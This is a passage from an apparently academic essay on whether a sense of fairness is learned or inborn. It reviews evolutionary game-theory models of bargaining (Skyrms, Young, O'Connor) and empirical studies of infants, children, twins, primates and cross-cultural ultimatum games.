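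Binmore (2006) replies in *Why do people cooperate?* that fairness evolved before our ancestors could talk well enough to negotiate, so bargaining was not an alternative. This answers the first half of the dilemma well, but his answer to the second half is less convincing. He says that watching one's neighbours takes almost no effort in a small community, and that his own neighbours in a village seemed to enjoy it. That may be true in a village, but nobody is watching a person who finds honey alone in a forest. He does make a fair point that signals of good character can be faked, since newspapers are full of stories about successful deceivers.

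In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), Herbert Gintis argues that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable in games with several players, meaning that a population disturbed from one need not return to it. He instead explains cooperation by strong reciprocity, a built-in willingness to cooperate and to punish even at a personal loss. Binmore replies that no single strategy in an indefinitely repeated game could pass Gintis's test, so under that test evolution could never settle anywhere. Binmore's work with Larry Samuelson suggests that populations drift for long periods among equilibria with equal payoffs. He also says that punishing often takes no more than a cold greeting, and that people who stay friendly to an outcast risk becoming outcasts themselves.

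Ross (2006), in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, sides with Binmore against both critics. According to Binmore, one of Ross's arguments is that strong reciprocity would have had to appear in a single large jump. Binmore thinks Gintis could avoid this objection by saying that it grew out of ordinary self-interested reciprocity, but still doubts that people are so inflexible.

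Both sides appeal to experiments. Binmore's best evidence is that people change their behaviour as they learn. More than half of newcomers cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in related games where each player can contribute to a common fund, two surveys found that about 90 per cent of players end up giving nothing. He thinks the early generosity is a habit people bring from outside the game. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described such a game to her assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they at once called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers punish those who do not contribute to a real harambee, but the players gave generously even though the game had no such penalty.

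This evidence supports the view that fair division is a convention people follow out of habit, which fits Binmore's theory well. It is weaker evidence that habit alone explains fair division. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, which he traces to a time when everyone in the group was a relative. The remaining dispute is over how large and how reliable those sacrifices are.

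### Populations that do not reason

Binmore's foragers never consciously calculate, but the procedure he ascribes to them is still demanding. Other theorists have tried to do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary game theory as the study of how agents with limited rationality arrive at outcomes through inductive learning. In the simplest evolutionary models, the agents do not learn. Each has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common.

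Biologists call the standard version of this process the replicator dynamics. If a fraction p of the population follows some strategy, the fraction in the next round is

p′ = p × (what the strategy earns / what the population earns on average)

The formula applies both to animals that inherit a strategy and to people who copy whoever is doing well. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used it in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) to study the Nash demand game. In one version of the game, people meet at random and each claim 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a cake.

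A claim of 1/3 always succeeds. A claim of 1/2 succeeds unless the other person claims 2/3, and a claim of 2/3 succeeds only against 1/3. If the three types are equally common, those who claim 1/3 earn 1/3. Those who claim 1/2 succeed two times in three and also earn 1/3, while those who claim 2/3 succeed one time in three and earn 2/9. By the formula, the first two groups each grow to 3/8 of the population, and the group claiming 2/3 shrinks to 1/4. Now a claim of 1/2 succeeds three times in four and earns 3/8, more than either other claim. That claim goes on to take over the population, and once everyone claims half, neither of the others can spread.

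Fair division has become universal and stable in this population, though nobody in it has any idea of fairness. But the result depends on the starting point. Suppose that half the population claims 1/3 and the other half claims 2/3. The modest, who claim 1/3, always get it. The greedy, who claim 2/3, succeed half the time, so they also earn 1/3 on average. Somebody who claims 1/2 also succeeds half the time, but earns only 1/4 on average. Fair claimants therefore die out, even though everybody would be better off if all claimed half. This mix also corrects itself, because the greedy meet each other more often and earn less when they become more common, and earn more when they become rarer.

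Skyrms therefore asked how often each result occurs. He cut the cake into ten slices and started 10,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of claims. About 62 per cent ended with everyone claiming five slices. Most of the others ended with some people claiming four and others claiming six. Fair division is the most likely outcome, but a process that fails to produce it more than a third of the time doesn't explain why equal splitting seems so natural to people.

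Skyrms's remedy was to drop the assumption that people meet at random. Relatives and neighbours tend to behave alike and to meet each other more often than strangers do. Let e be the chance that a person is paired with someone of the same type, with random pairing otherwise. In the mixed population of modest and greedy claimants, someone who claims 1/2 now earns

1/4 + e/2

while the others still earn 1/3. Fair claimants can invade once e is greater than 1/6. Above that level the unequal state is no longer stable, and every population that includes all three types ends up claiming half. The reason is simple enough. Fair claimants do well with their own kind, whereas two greedy people ruin each other.

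D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, questioned whether Skyrms was justified in assuming this kind of pairing. A greedy person does better by avoiding other greedy people and finding a modest one. If greedy people can do this, the pairing works against fairness. Suppose that in the three-claim game they avoid each other whenever a modest partner is available. The population then settles at two greedy people for every modest one, and a fair claimant who meets others at random succeeds only a third of the time and earns 1/6, down from 1/4. Non-random pairing can therefore strengthen an unequal state as easily as break it up, so modellers have to give some reason for the pairing they assume.

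*Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* answers D'Arms and colleagues with a spatial model, in which people deal with those around them. Jason McKenzie Alexander and Skyrms had used the same idea in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), where people on a grid copy whichever neighbour is doing best. A small cluster of fair claimants does well because they mostly meet each other. Their neighbours copy them and the cluster grows, so almost every run ends in equal division, without anyone having to recognise anyone else's type. The model is plausible for a farming village, where people can't easily choose their neighbours, but less plausible for a city or a market, where a greedy person can go looking for someone to exploit.

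### Why the Nash solution turns up

Skyrms's players are all alike. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist Peyton Young modeled two groups with different roles, such as landowners and tenants, and made the players a little more rational. Before each bargain, a player hears about a sample of recent bargains and makes the claim that would do best against the other side's claims in that sample. Occasionally a player makes a claim at random. Young called this process adaptive play.

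Suppose the custom gives owners 70 and tenants 30, and claims go up in steps of 5. A few tenants mistakenly claim 35. An owner who hears about them can still claim 70 and get nothing whenever he meets such a tenant, or he can claim a certain 65. Giving up 5 out of 70 is worthwhile if more than about 7 per cent of the tenants in his sample claimed 35. If some owners mistakenly claim 75, a tenant who lowers her claim to 25 gives up 5 out of 30, which is worthwhile only if more than about 17 per cent of the owners in her sample claimed 75. Fewer mistakes are therefore needed to move the custom towards the tenants than away from them. At an equal split, both thresholds are 10 per cent.

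Over a very long time, chance mistakes move the custom towards equality and tend to keep it there. This happens because the side with the larger share has more to lose from a failed bargain, and it does not require anyone to dislike inequality.

In general, how readily each side gives way depends on what proportion of its utility it would lose by making a small concession. These proportions are equal at the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' utilities, which is the Nash solution. Young showed that society spends nearly all its time at or near this division if mistakes are rare, claims can vary by small steps, and both sides draw equally large samples. Nash had derived it from conditions on ideally rational agreement, while Young's people only react to what they hear about past bargains.

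The Nash solution is an equal split only if the parties are in the same position, and the same is generally true of Young's model. If owners' utility rises in step with money but tenants' utility rises with its square root, because the first few coins matter most to them, owners end up with two thirds of the money. Owners also end up with two thirds if both groups' utility rises in step with money but owners hear about twice as many bargains as tenants, because it then takes twice as many mistakes to sway them. However, the half-and-half split wins regardless of such differences if people change places, so that some are owners on one occasion and tenants on another.

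In *Nash, Bargaining and Evolution* (2021), Justin Bruner examines what evolution has to do with Nash's solution. A small example shows how the product of payoffs can matter even when nobody calculates it. Suppose owners and tenants copy successful members of their own group, and only two divisions are in play, 50 to 50 and 70 to 30 in the owners' favour. An owner gains by claiming 70 if more than five sevenths of the tenants are claiming 30. A tenant gains by claiming 50 if more than three fifths of the owners are claiming 50. About 29 per cent of all starting mixtures push both groups directly towards equal shares, and about 17 per cent push both towards 70 and 30. From the rest, the population could go either way. For any two divisions of this kind, more starting mixtures lead directly to the one with the larger product, and here the products are 2,500 and 2,100. But 17 per cent is not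 negligible, and a population that has settled at 70 and 30 will stay there unless something disturbs it.

### Visible groups

In Skyrms's game, an unequal custom is wasteful. Half the people claim 2/3 of the cake and half claim 1/3, without knowing whom they will meet. Two greedy people often meet and get nothing, and when two modest people meet, they leave a third of the cake uneaten. On average, a pair gets only two thirds of the cake. The waste disappears if people can see who is supposed to get more.

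In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001), Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated agents that each claimed 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. Each agent remembered what earlier opponents had claimed and usually made the claim that would do best against those memories, but occasionally chose at random. When the agents all looked the same, they often settled on 50 each. The researchers then gave every agent one of two coloured tags, unrelated to skill, wealth or need, and let the agents keep separate memories for each colour. In many runs, agents of one colour came to claim 70 from the other colour and get it, while agents of the same colour kept splitting equally.

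Such a custom lasts because the two claims are a Nash equilibrium. If blues claim 70 and greens claim 30, neither a blue nor a green gains by claiming 50 instead, so the custom can last even if nobody thinks blues deserve more. In the very long run, chance mistakes favour a return to equal shares, as in Young's model, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memories. A class system can therefore last longer than any period its members would care about.

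Cailin O'Connor develops this into a general account in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). Many tasks go better if people do different things, such as one partner in a household cooking while the other fetches water. Two people who are exactly alike have no way to decide who does which. A visible difference such as gender solves the problem, so people have a reason to pay attention to gender even if the sexes are equally good at both jobs. But once people treat the groups differently, unequal divisions between them can also become stable.

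O'Connor also shows that a smaller group may lose out merely because it is small. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population and everyone meets at random. Its members deal with the majority in nine encounters out of ten, while majority members deal with the minority in only one out of ten, so the minority learns how to treat the other group much faster. Suppose also that people can claim 4, 5 or 6 slices out of 10, and that all three claims are equally common before any custom exists. A claim of 4 always succeeds and earns 4, while a claim of 5 earns 3.3 on average and a claim of 6 earns 2. The minority therefore moves towards claiming 4 before the majority has adjusted, and the majority then gets the most by claiming 6 from the minority. This disadvantage is only a tendency, because with other payoffs the faster learners can come out ahead.

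These results change how we should interpret Skyrms's 62 per cent, because his populations had no visible groups and every human society has them. The models explain well why people who see each other as the same sort share equally. They also offer a disturbing explanation of how the same people can treat an unequal share as normal for somebody they see as different. The valley where landowners and tenants split every harvest evenly is harder to explain, since everyone there can tell an owner from a tenant. Young's condition that people sometimes change places would help, but landowners seldom become tenants.

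### Behaving fairly and feeling owed

Fair division can therefore become a convention among agents with no sense of fairness. But a fairness norm also involves resentment of people who break it, and Skyrms's players do not resent anything. Volkov discusses this complaint in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, noting that critics say modellers never specify what such models are supposed to explain. He proposes explaining moral emotions and defining each one by its function. If anger is whatever leads people to retaliate against those who take too much, a modeller can include it as a strategy and see whether it spreads.

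Sugden's crossroads example suggests how people might come to resent breaches of a mere convention. Drivers count on each other to follow the rule, so they get angry at anyone who disappoints them and puts them at risk by breaking it. This explanation seems right, but it works equally well for an unjust rule. In a society where blues take 70, a blue who expects 70 and meets a green demanding half would have the same grounds for anger as the driver. Sugden's account also gives the green no grounds for anger at getting 30, since no one has broken the rule, yet people do sometimes resent a custom that everyone around them keeps.

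Hume thought that self-interest first led people to set up rules of justice, but that they came to approve of the rules morally through sympathy with those whom injustice harms. He considered sympathy part of human nature, so his account requires something inborn to turn a convention into a moral rule, though not an instinct for equal shares.

The demand game can capture little of this, because no player sees a low offer and decides whether to accept it. None of Skyrms's three strategies can represent a responder who gives up 2 euros to stop a stranger from keeping 8.

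## Is there an inborn disposition to fairness?

According to naturalists, the responder whom Skyrms's models leave out turns down 2 euros because unfair treatment makes her angry, and she did not have to learn that anger. Philosophers proposed something similar long before there were experiments. Francis Hutcheson argued in 1725 that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of kindness as directly as they see colour, without first working out what they stand to gain. His former student Adam Smith saw no need for a separate sense. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he traced justice to the resentment people feel when they are injured, which an impartial spectator shares by imagining himself in the victim's place. But Hutcheson was mostly concerned with benevolence and Smith with injuries such as theft, and neither claimed that people are born expecting equal shares. Psychologists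 have since tested whether they are.

### Four meanings of "inborn"

People who call a trait inborn may mean that it appears early in life, that people everywhere have it, that it is heritable, or that it develops without instruction. A trait can have one of these properties and lack the others. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, but they learned that preference in the womb. Beards grow without instruction, but only years after birth. Adults in every society know that fire burns, but each of them had to learn it.

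Heritability causes the most confusion, because it sounds as if it meant "inherited". It is a fraction:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* distinguishes innateness from heritability, which concerns variation among the people of one population. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, yet the number of fingers has low heritability because most people with fewer than ten lost the others in accidents. Skill at basketball would be heritable wherever tall people play better, even though everyone has to learn the game.

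The dispute is mainly about whether fairness develops without instruction. Anyone who claims that it is inborn has to show that children come to expect or demand fair division even when their surroundings would not have taught them to. Researchers cannot remove the influence of a child's surroundings, so they look for indirect evidence. If the expectation appears very early, children had little time to learn it. If it appears in societies that divide things in very different ways, local practice probably did not produce it.

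The naturalist also has to show that children react to the division itself. A child who pushes away a small biscuit may only be disappointed with the biscuit, and might have pushed it away even if nobody else had received a bigger one.

### What infants expect

Infants cannot explain what they think is fair, so psychologists measure how long they look at things, assuming that infants look longer at what they did not expect. In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed 47 infants films in which an actor shared crackers or milk between two people, with a black screen hiding the amounts until the end. The infants then saw still pictures of an equal outcome, such as two crackers each, and an unequal one, such as three crackers for one person and one for the other. They looked at the unequal outcome for 10.6 seconds on average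 and at the equal one for 8.1. The difference disappeared when the pictures showed only the food, without the people, so the infants were not simply drawn to unequal amounts.

Other researchers found similar results with different materials. Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) had 19-month-olds watch an experimenter divide two items between two identical puppet giraffes. The infants looked longer when one giraffe got both items, but not when the giraffes were lifeless. Geraci and Surian (2011), in *The developmental roots of fairness*, also tested which distributor infants would reach for. The infants, aged 16 months on average, watched cartoons in which one animal shared things equally between two others and another shared them unequally. When offered pictures of the two distributors, most infants reached for the fair one.

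Results for infants under a year are mixed. Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville (2018), in *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, report that Ziv and Sommerville found no expectation of equality at 6 or 9 months, while another team found one at 10 months. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, suspected that the earlier tasks were too hard, and used only two items. In one of their experiments, 9-month-olds looked for 22.6 seconds when an experimenter divided the items unequally between puppets, and for 14.6 seconds when the division was equal. When the experimenter only uncovered items that were already in front of the puppets, the infants looked about equally long at both outcomes. They seem to expect a person who hands things out to do so equally, which is closer to fairness than a preference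 for equal numbers of items.

Someone who thinks fairness is learned can answer that nine months is long enough to learn what to expect. Infants watch people hand out food every day, and an infant who has usually seen each person get one portion will be surprised when one person gets two, even without having any moral principle. Meristo and Surian (2014), in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, conclude from work with 10-month-olds that the foundations of morality do not depend on parental feedback or language. That may be right, but it only rules out learning by praise, scolding or explanation, and infants can learn a great deal by watching. Buyukozer Dawkins and her co-authors themselves mention evidence that having older siblings affects how infants of 12 to 15 months respond, which suggests that experience matters.

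The best evidence that expectations of fairness are learned comes from Kenya. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, showed the same animation to 54 infants between 12 and 20 months old. An orange circle with a face gave two triangles one strawberry each, or gave both strawberries to one triangle. Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal outcome, as Western infants had in earlier studies. Samburu infants, who come from a herding society that ranks people strictly by age and sex, looked longer at the equal outcome. Kikuyu infants, who come from a neighbouring people with a less pronounced hierarchy, looked about equally long at both. Meristo and Zeidler suggest that Samburu infants often see hand-outs that look unequal because the adults are balancing favours over months or years.

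If this result holds up, infants are not born expecting equal shares, but they may be born ready to notice how people around them share and to expect the same. But each infant saw only one of the two outcomes, so only about ten Samburu infants and eight Swedish infants saw each one. The researchers also acknowledge that infants sometimes look longer at what they expected when a task is difficult, so the Samburu infants may have shared the Swedish infants' expectation but found the film harder to follow. The study needs to be repeated with more infants before the finding can count as strong evidence.

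The same is true of much of the research it challenges. Lucca later led a replication by 37 laboratories of a famous experiment in which infants seemed to prefer a puppet that helped another puppet to one that hindered it. About half of the 567 infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. The experiment tested helping and used younger infants than Geraci and Surian's, so the replication does not refute the results on fairness. But it shows that a finding about infant morality based on small samples can seem secure for over a decade.

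Even the successful studies found large differences between infants. Schmidt and Sommerville let 38 of the infants in their study choose between two toys and then had a stranger ask for one. Of the 12 who handed over the toy they liked better, 11 had looked longer at the unequal division. Of the 14 who handed over the other toy, 12 had looked longer at the equal division. They conclude that generous infants pay attention to fairness and selfish ones to the physical details of the scene, such as how long the actor's arm moved towards each person. The link between sharing and looking is hard to explain if infants were only reacting to shapes, but it also means that although infants expected equality on average, a sizeable group showed the opposite pattern.

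If 15-month-olds do expect equality, they cannot have learned it from their own bargaining, as one version of the bargaining account would require. According to Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, children do not begin to adjust what they give a partner according to what that partner gave them until they are about three and a half. Infants with this expectation must have either inherited it or picked it up from the customs of people who had bargained before them.

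### What children will give up

Infants give up nothing by expecting a stranger to share equally, and children are much slower to act on this principle when they would have to give something up themselves. Schmidt and Sommerville describe an experiment in which children who had received a sweet chose whether an anonymous partner should get one too. Children under seven or eight did not reliably say yes, even though they would have lost nothing by it. Yet children of three and a half divide things fairly between other people.

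Young children share more equally after working together. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, had pairs of toddlers pull ropes to bring a board within reach, which gave three marbles to one child and one to the other. Around the age of three, the child with three often handed one over so that each had two. Children did this much more often after pulling together than when they had worked separately for their marbles or had simply found them. Chimpanzees in a similar set-up let a partner have food equally often whether or not they had worked together.

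Parents tell children to share in general, so if three-year-olds were only obeying that instruction, they should also have shared the marbles they found. But a child may have learned something more specific from experience, for instance that playmates complain and leave when they get less from a joint game. Jan Engelmann and Michael Tomasello argue that joint work is the setting in which the sense of fairness develops, at about age three. Surian and Margoni (2020), in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, a commentary on their theory, object to this timetable, citing the evidence from infants. Both sides could be right, since Engelmann and Tomasello are describing what children do with their own marbles and Surian and Margoni what children expect from other people.

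The largest test of which divisions children will reject is *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015). The researchers tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter laid out sweets for both children, and one child decided whether to accept the division. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Sometimes the division gave the deciding child one sweet and the other child four, and sometimes the reverse.

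Children in all seven societies came to reject the smaller share by middle childhood, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States did older children also come to reject the larger share. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives separate weights to the dislike of having less than others and the dislike of having more, and the two seem to have different origins. The dislike of having less is a good candidate for an inborn disposition, while the dislike of having more looks more like something that some societies teach.

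The dislike of getting less than someone else looks like the most universal part of the disposition, but it is also the part that has least to do with fairness towards others. A child who rejects one sweet when another child would get four might be frustrated at missing the four, or might want to stop a rival from getting them. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people reject small shares more often when somebody else gets more, but also reject some when nobody else is affected. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review that also covers children, cites evidence that spite is one reason why children reject the smaller share. Refusing the larger share is a clearer sign of a principle, because a selfish or spiteful child has no reason to do it.

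Unwillingness to have more than others can nevertheless be quite strong where it appears. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) reports on 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. From the age of five, they preferred throwing away a spare item to keeping it and having more than another child. Adults usually tell children not to waste things, so it would be odd for them to have taught this. But Finnish children also constantly hear that everyone should get the same, and they may be applying that rule more strictly than adults would.

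### Twins

If genes affect how people respond to unfair offers, identical twins should resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior* (Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 653 Swedish twins who played the ultimatum game for real money. Each twin stated the lowest offer they would accept, which averaged about a third of the sum. The correlation between twins' lowest acceptable offers was 0.39 for identical pairs and −0.04 for fraternal pairs.

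In the simplest model, identical twins share all their genetic variants and fraternal twins share half, while both kinds of twins share a home to the same extent. If *a* is the part of the variation due to genes and *c* the part due to the shared home, the correlations should be

identical pairs: a + c

fraternal pairs: a/2 + c

Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives the genetic part:

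a = 2 × (0.39 − (−0.04)) = 0.86

This figure cannot be right, because 0.86 is more than twice the correlation between identical twins. If genes alone made twins alike, the fraternal correlation should be about 0.2, so the measured one is probably too low by chance. Wallace and colleagues fitted the model to all the data at once and estimated that genes account for a little over 40 per cent of the variation. They found that the shared home had very little influence.

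Genetic information explains at least 40 per cent of the differences between people's decisions. A blog post from the week of publication, *Genetics and Ultimatum Game* (2007), misreported this as 40 per cent or more of the decisions themselves. Genes could explain why one Swede holds out for half the sum while another takes a tenth, yet have nothing to do with why Swedes on average want a third. Wallace and colleagues point out, in a passage quoted in another post, *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), that heritability measures variation around an average and gives no direct evidence of how that average evolved. Even an inborn disposition would have a heritability of zero if everyone inherited it in exactly the same strength.

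The finding about the shared home is harder to explain if fairness is learned, because twins who learned their standards from their parents should resemble each other whether or not they are identical. Those who think fairness is learned could reply that children learn it from the whole society. A twin study within Sweden would miss this influence, because what every Swedish child learns at school and from other children cannot explain differences among Swedes.

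Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, tried to separate the standard people start with from the speed at which they change it. They had 93 pairs of young Chinese twins respond to offers of between 4 and 50 per cent of the sum. The model assumes that each offer from a human shifts the player's norm, meaning the share he or she expects:

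new norm = old norm + α × (offer − old norm)

The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap between the expected and actual offer that the player closes each time. With an α of 0.1, a player who expects 40 per cent and is offered 20 per cent will next expect 38 per cent. The players also received offers from a computer, but the model fitted their behaviour best when those offers left the norm unchanged.

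Jin and colleagues estimate that genes account for 41 per cent of the variation in the starting norm and 36 per cent of the variation in the learning rate. So even the ability to pick up a new norm may be partly heritable, which fits the view that people inherit a readiness to learn whatever norm is current. But the estimates are rough. The figure for the learning rate comes from a model that leaves out the effect of a shared home. When the researchers included it, the genetic share fell to 25 per cent, with a margin of error from zero to 55 per cent. *Born for fairness* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) had earlier estimated a genetic contribution of 24 to 35 per cent to the rejection of unfair offers, using 110 pairs of Chinese twins. Together, these studies make it likely that genes affect how people respond to low offers, but they cannot show whether the genes work through a concern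 for fairness or through something more general, such as a hot temper.

### Monkeys, chimpanzees and disappointment

If other primates also objected to unequal treatment, a disposition to fairness would probably be older than human culture. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported in 2003 that capuchin monkeys do object, based on a study of five females. Each monkey traded a token for a piece of cucumber, which she would normally eat. When she saw another monkey get a grape for the same token, she often refused to trade or threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

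In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects 2 euros takes 8 away from the proposer, but a monkey who refuses her cucumber does not take away the other monkey's grape. She only falls further behind, as *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a monkey who minded being behind should therefore keep the cucumber. She could be refusing it in protest at the experimenter, who might then treat her better, or she might have lost interest in cucumber after seeing a grape.

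To separate these explanations, researchers showed animals the better food without giving it to a partner, for example by putting a grape in an empty cage. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 such studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. When better food was on display, the odds that an animal refused its own were about two thirds higher. When a partner received the better food, the odds did not rise measurably further. The same held for chimpanzees and capuchins, the two most-tested species. The animals seem to have refused because they were disappointed with their own food.

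The result doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the margin of error for the added effect of a partner runs from odds about a third lower to odds about 40 per cent higher. Ritov and colleagues also left out the research on dogs, which measures refusals differently and has often found a response to inequality. They could not get data from seven other eligible studies, though only one of these had reported that animals object to inequality. For the moment, anyone who cites the capuchins as evidence of an ancient sense of fairness has to explain why an empty cage produces nearly the same response as a partner.

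Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello avoided the problem of pointless refusals by having chimpanzees play an ultimatum game. In *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game* (2007), one chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two trays, each with ten raisins already divided between the players, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The other, the responder, could pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat, or leave it so that neither could. Responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something, including two raisins out of ten even when the proposer could have offered five. They refused more often when the tray held nothing for them, so they seem to have understood that they could refuse.

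Unlike people, chimpanzees therefore behave much like the selfish responder of economic theory. This weakens the idea that humans inherited a sense of fairness from the ancestors they share with other apes, but the disposition could still have evolved later, in humans only. Ritov and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because people became unusually dependent on partners outside the family, or because other animals cannot keep track of who got what. But we would expect the same difference if fairness is learned, because chimpanzees have no comparable body of rules to teach their young.

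### Fifteen societies and sixty countries

Until the 1990s, nearly all ultimatum game players lived in industrial societies, and most were students. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). The average offer ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People did not play as the selfish model predicts in any of the societies.

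Responders differed even more. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all of the low offers they received. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, which can't be explained by a dislike of getting the smaller share. In these two societies, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, and players seem to have treated generous offers as such gifts. Whale hunters need large crews and have detailed rules for dividing a whale, whereas Machiguenga families mostly work alone and rarely deal with strangers. In each case, people brought a custom from daily life into the game, much as the Orma did when they recognised the harambee.

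Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more. In a second round of experiments, Henrich and colleagues measured market involvement more carefully, as the share of a household's calories that it buys. The model in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) predicts that ultimatum offers will be about 20 percentage points higher in a society that buys all its food and follows a world religion than in one that grows or catches all its food and has a local religion. Henrich and colleagues argue that norms of fair dealing with strangers developed along with markets, because trade is difficult without them. But people who already dealt fairly with strangers may have found it easier to start trading, and a comparison of societies at one moment can't separate these explanations.

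This pattern strongly supports the view that fairness norms are learned. Genetic differences between populations are very unlikely to explain it, and if the sense of fairness were a fixed preference for equal shares, a Machiguenga proposer should have been embarrassed to offer only a quarter. A naturalist can reply that people in different places understand the game differently. The money comes from a foreign researcher, and a Machiguenga who sees it as the proposer's good luck has no reason to feel cheated by a small gift. The same person might be furious if a partner kept three quarters of a fish they had caught together. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because if local custom determines which situations call for fairness and how much is enough, little is inborn beyond a readiness to feel cheated.

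People also disagree about what makes an unequal share fair. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello had children from three societies divide what they had earned together in a game. German children divided the rewards in proportion to each child's contribution. Samburu children took no account of contributions. Children of the ǂAkhoe Haiǁom in Namibia, who still live partly by hunting and gathering, gave contributions little weight and divided the rewards more equally than either of the other groups. Even toddlers do not always expect equal division. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* cites a finding that 17-month-olds expect people to favour their own group when there is not enough for everyone.

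For *Fairness Across the World* (2025), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues asked a similar question of more than 65,000 adults in 60 countries. Participants decided whether to redistribute money between two workers, only one of whom had been paid. Some heard that luck had decided who was paid, and others that the better worker had received the money. Across the world, the reason for the inequality mattered more to people than whether redistribution would waste some of the money. But the view that inequality is fair when it reflects performance and unfair when it reflects luck was most common in Western countries. Elsewhere, more people either equalised the payments whatever the reason or left them unequal even when luck had decided.

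## Why would natural selection favour agents who pay to be treated fairly?

Suppose people inherit a readiness to feel cheated, and it makes them turn down low offers. This disposition costs them money. If half the offers are 2 euros out of 10 and half are 5, a responder who accepts everything averages 3.50 euros, while one who refuses the offers of 2 averages 2.50. Whatever the mix of offers, a responder who accepts them all never earns less than one who faces the same offers and refuses some. If earnings affect how many children people raise, refusers should have died out long ago.

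The same problem arises if people learn the disposition instead of inheriting it, because people who copy whoever is doing well will copy the responder who accepts. Arguing that refusal is good for the group doesn't help either. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues point out in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that a group whose members offer and accept next to nothing earns the same on average as one whose members split evenly, since both groups share out the whole sum every time.

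Being willing to refuse low offers, however, costs nothing if nobody makes them. A taste for fairness could therefore survive if something keeps low offers rare, or if refusers gain enough in other ways to outweigh the money they lose.

### A reputation for refusing

People who deal with each other in a village usually know something about each other's past. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, added this kind of knowledge to the ultimatum game. Each simulated player has a usual offer and a minimum they will accept. A proposer makes their usual offer unless they know that the responder has accepted less before, in which case they offer that lower amount. Occasionally, a proposer tries offering slightly less than usual.

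Refusing low offers can earn someone more on average if enough proposers know who has accepted them before. Suppose proposers usually offer 4 euros out of 10, but one time in ten they try 3. Ann accepts 3 and Ben does not. Ben gets nothing one time in ten, so he averages 3.60. Ann averages 3.90 from proposers who don't know her record, but those who know she once accepted 3 always offer her 3. Ben therefore earns more than Ann if over a third of proposers know her record.

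Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *Reward and punishment* using simplified games, including a version of the ultimatum game. The opportunity to punish or reward others did not by itself lead players to behave fairly, but reputation could.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, prefer to call the mechanism commitment. Refusing an offer still loses money, but being the kind of person who refuses brings better offers, provided that others can tell. They rebuilt the model with fewer restrictions, letting proposers raise their offer to a responder they knew to be demanding. As proposers became more likely to know a responder's minimum, responders came to demand more. Proposers also began offering more to people they knew nothing about, because a stranger was now more likely to refuse. When proposers always knew the minimum, the advantage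 shifted completely to responders, because a proposer who knows that a responder will refuse anything less does best to meet almost any demand.

How much proposers know about responders should depend on the responders, because demanding ones want others to know they are demanding, while undemanding ones would rather keep quiet. Akdeniz and van Veelen leave this out of their model, but they cite experimental evidence that people can predict with some success who will refuse an offer, even without knowing that person's past. People might be able to predict this from a visibly hot temper alone.

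How often people refuse a low offer depends on whether a person or a computer chose it, and on what else the proposer could have offered. This also fits the commitment explanation, because a readiness to refuse can bring better offers only from someone who has a choice. Someone who only disliked unequal payoffs would refuse the same split regardless of who chose it or what the alternatives were.

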